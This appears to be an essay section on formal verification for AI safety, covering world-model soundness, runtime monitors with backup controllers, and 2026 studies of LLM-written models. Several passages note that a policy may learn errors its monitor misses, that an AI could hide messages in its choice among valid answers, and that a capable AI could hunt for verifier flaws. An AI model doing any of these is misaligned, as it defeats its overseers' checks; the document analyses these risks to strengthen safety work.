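Dalrymple and colleagues also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that optimizing further gains nothing. This removes the pressure to find the plan with the most extreme safety score. It does not change the share of passing plans that are unsafe, and it helps little if the planner still maximizes something else. Suppose 1,000 plans pass and ten of them are unsafe. A planner that picks one at random chooses an unsafe plan 1% of the time. But if the ten save time by cutting corners in ways the model does not represent, they may be the fastest, in which case a planner that picks the fastest plan will always choose an unsafe one. The team gets the full benefit only if the planner does not maximize anything else either, which means giving up some performance.

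For some tasks, the verifier could prove that only one solution satisfies the specification. Ammann proposes this to stop an AI system from hiding messages in its choice among valid answers. Such a proof would also stop the system from choosing among plans that the verifier wrongly passed, though the one plan that passes could still be unsafe.

The last proposal is to monitor the system while it runs and have a backup controller take over if observations no longer match the model. A self-driving car cannot just switch off at speed, so the backup must be able to bring it to a safe state. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier looks about two steps ahead and checks whether the backup could still recover from there, so it never has to approve a long plan. If the backup could not recover, it takes over immediately.

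Monitoring can stop many model errors from causing harm, although it does not stop a search from selecting them. Suppose e is 0.001, and the monitor and backup together prevent harm from 99% of model errors. The bound for 1,000 steps then rises from 37% to 99%. The 99% prevention rate must hold for the errors that the chosen policy runs into, and a policy that loses reward whenever the backup takes over may learn to make errors that the monitor misses. The team must also know which states the backup can recover from. For irreversible harm, such as the release of a pathogen, the warning may come too late.

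### The dispute over proofs about models

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes at length, argues that proofs can only be about simplified representations of the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, its engineers had a proof that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof about the landing. Dickson adds that a useful model would need detailed data on the starting conditions, and that AI is more likely to help with proofs than with the harder work of modelling and specification.

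Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a related objection. A developer who offers a proof relative to a model still has to convince others that the model matches reality, so the proof only moves the problem to the model. He would rather people spent the time asking what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* argues more generally that certifying a model would require showing that it represents every condition that could affect the result. Enlarging the model only raises the same question about the larger model, and the world may change after the check.

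Ammann agrees that no model is perfect, but replies that a guarantee needs a model whose claims are true, not one that predicts exactly, so complete data about the starting conditions isn't necessary. She and Dalrymple et al. also point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world. A formal model at least makes these assumptions explicit, so outsiders can challenge them.

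Engineering gives the proponents some support, because it shows that imperfect models can make things safer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after the theory improved. But bridge engineers could check their theories against many bridges that had stood or fallen, and they did not search millions of designs for ones that passed the calculation.

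The two sides disagree more sharply about where sound models are possible. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving DNA sequences safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers that the synthesis machine would only need to check each sequence against a list approved by a biosafety board. The model would then not need to cover human biology, but the machine could not make a new sequence until the board had approved it.

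Ammann limits her claims to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as power grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do. In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite narrow, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is needed. He doubts that anyone can build sound models that are also useful, and asks for a demonstration. He likes run-time monitoring, but says it would be pointless for someone who believed they had a guarantee. That objection seems too strong, because a conditional guarantee is more useful when something checks its conditions.

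Omohundro argues that powerful AI systems will find every weakness in a design that lacks a proof. By the same reasoning, they will also find weaknesses in the model a proof relies on, so his argument supports trusting a proof only when that model is sound, not merely accurate.

### Work on model validity since 2025

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest effort described here, with a budget of £59 million according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. ARIA has since changed the programme's direction because, according to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI systems had improved so quickly that it made more sense to build verification tools for them than to train specialized systems. The agency moved £18 million to those tools and, as its *Safeguarded AI* funding page shows, cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop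 a general-purpose workflow.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to require such checks. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where much of what the model must represent is software. At the time of the thesis, it was still aiming for a modelling language that handles both probabilities and uncertainty that has no probabilities assigned to it. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

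Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems write the models of systems too complex to model by hand. Two other papers from 2026 tested models written by AI. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal world models. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict audit of whether they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 of those matched the reference model exactly. The average agreement was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match, and the most common fault was structure that the reference did not contain.

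Some of these differences may be harmless, because splitting one state into two lowers the score even if the predictions stay the same. The comparison also covered only the first three moves. Still, the results show that a model can pass a thorough consistency check without representing the intended problem. Djaffal and colleagues had not yet done their planned human review of less clearly defined situations.

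In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied game models that language models had written as code. A model passed the acceptance test if it predicted every move correctly in a sample of random games. One game had a tiebreak rule that decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A model without this rule could pass the test and was at least 98% accurate on the positions its planner visited. Yet a planner using an equivalent faulty model won 40% of its games, compared with 50% for a planner using the true rules.

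Aguilar Martín describes the expected harm as

danger = cost in play × (1 − rarity)^N,

where rarity is the probability that a random game triggers the missing rule and N is the number of games in the test. With a rarity of 2.5%, a test of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time, and a test of 100 games misses it 8% of the time. For a rule that affects one random game in 10,000, even a test of 2,000 games misses it 82% of the time. Giving the language models more example moves did not lead them to discover the missing rule, although they encoded it correctly when the instructions stated it.

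Aguilar Martín built a second game to show the problem at its worst. A faulty model of it made no mistakes in 2,000 random games, but a planner using the model lost every real game. Replacing one of the 2,000 with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. This check required access to the true rules, and the game was designed so that a competent planner always reached the faulty part. In the physical world, the equivalent is a real trial of the chosen plan.

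*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. Errors can also enter through sensors, memory, the execution of an action or later updates, and a proof about the predicted dynamics may cover none of these.

### Questions to put to a safety claim

1. Which distribution does the model's error figure describe? An average from held-out recordings is not a valid value for e. The bound (1 − e)^n needs a limit that holds at every step the policy may take, and 1 − n · ē needs an average over the steps it really takes.
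2. Which assumptions must hold in every case, and what happens if one of them fails? A claim that the model is sound should come with a reason beyond good test results, and with a monitor and backup if a failure would leave time to react.
3. Who or what searched for the plan, and could it consult the model or the verifier? An engineer who drew up the plan without using either has had little chance to exploit the model's errors. An optimizer may find them by accident, and a capable AI system may look for them.
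4. How many candidates did the search try, and how many passed? The count should include rejected plans, earlier rounds and any plans that led the team to adjust the model or the specification. A low pass rate is not reassuring in itself. If three out of 100,000 candidates pass, a false-pass rate of three in 100,000 would be enough to explain all of them.
5. What did the team test after the search had chosen the plan? The test should use the real world, or at least a model that the search could not consult and that does not share the first model's errors. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing a human to intervene. By the 3/n rule for independent trials, this limits the failure rate to about three per million miles, but only under the same conditions. Other drivers may begin to drive more aggressively around such cars once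 they are used to them.
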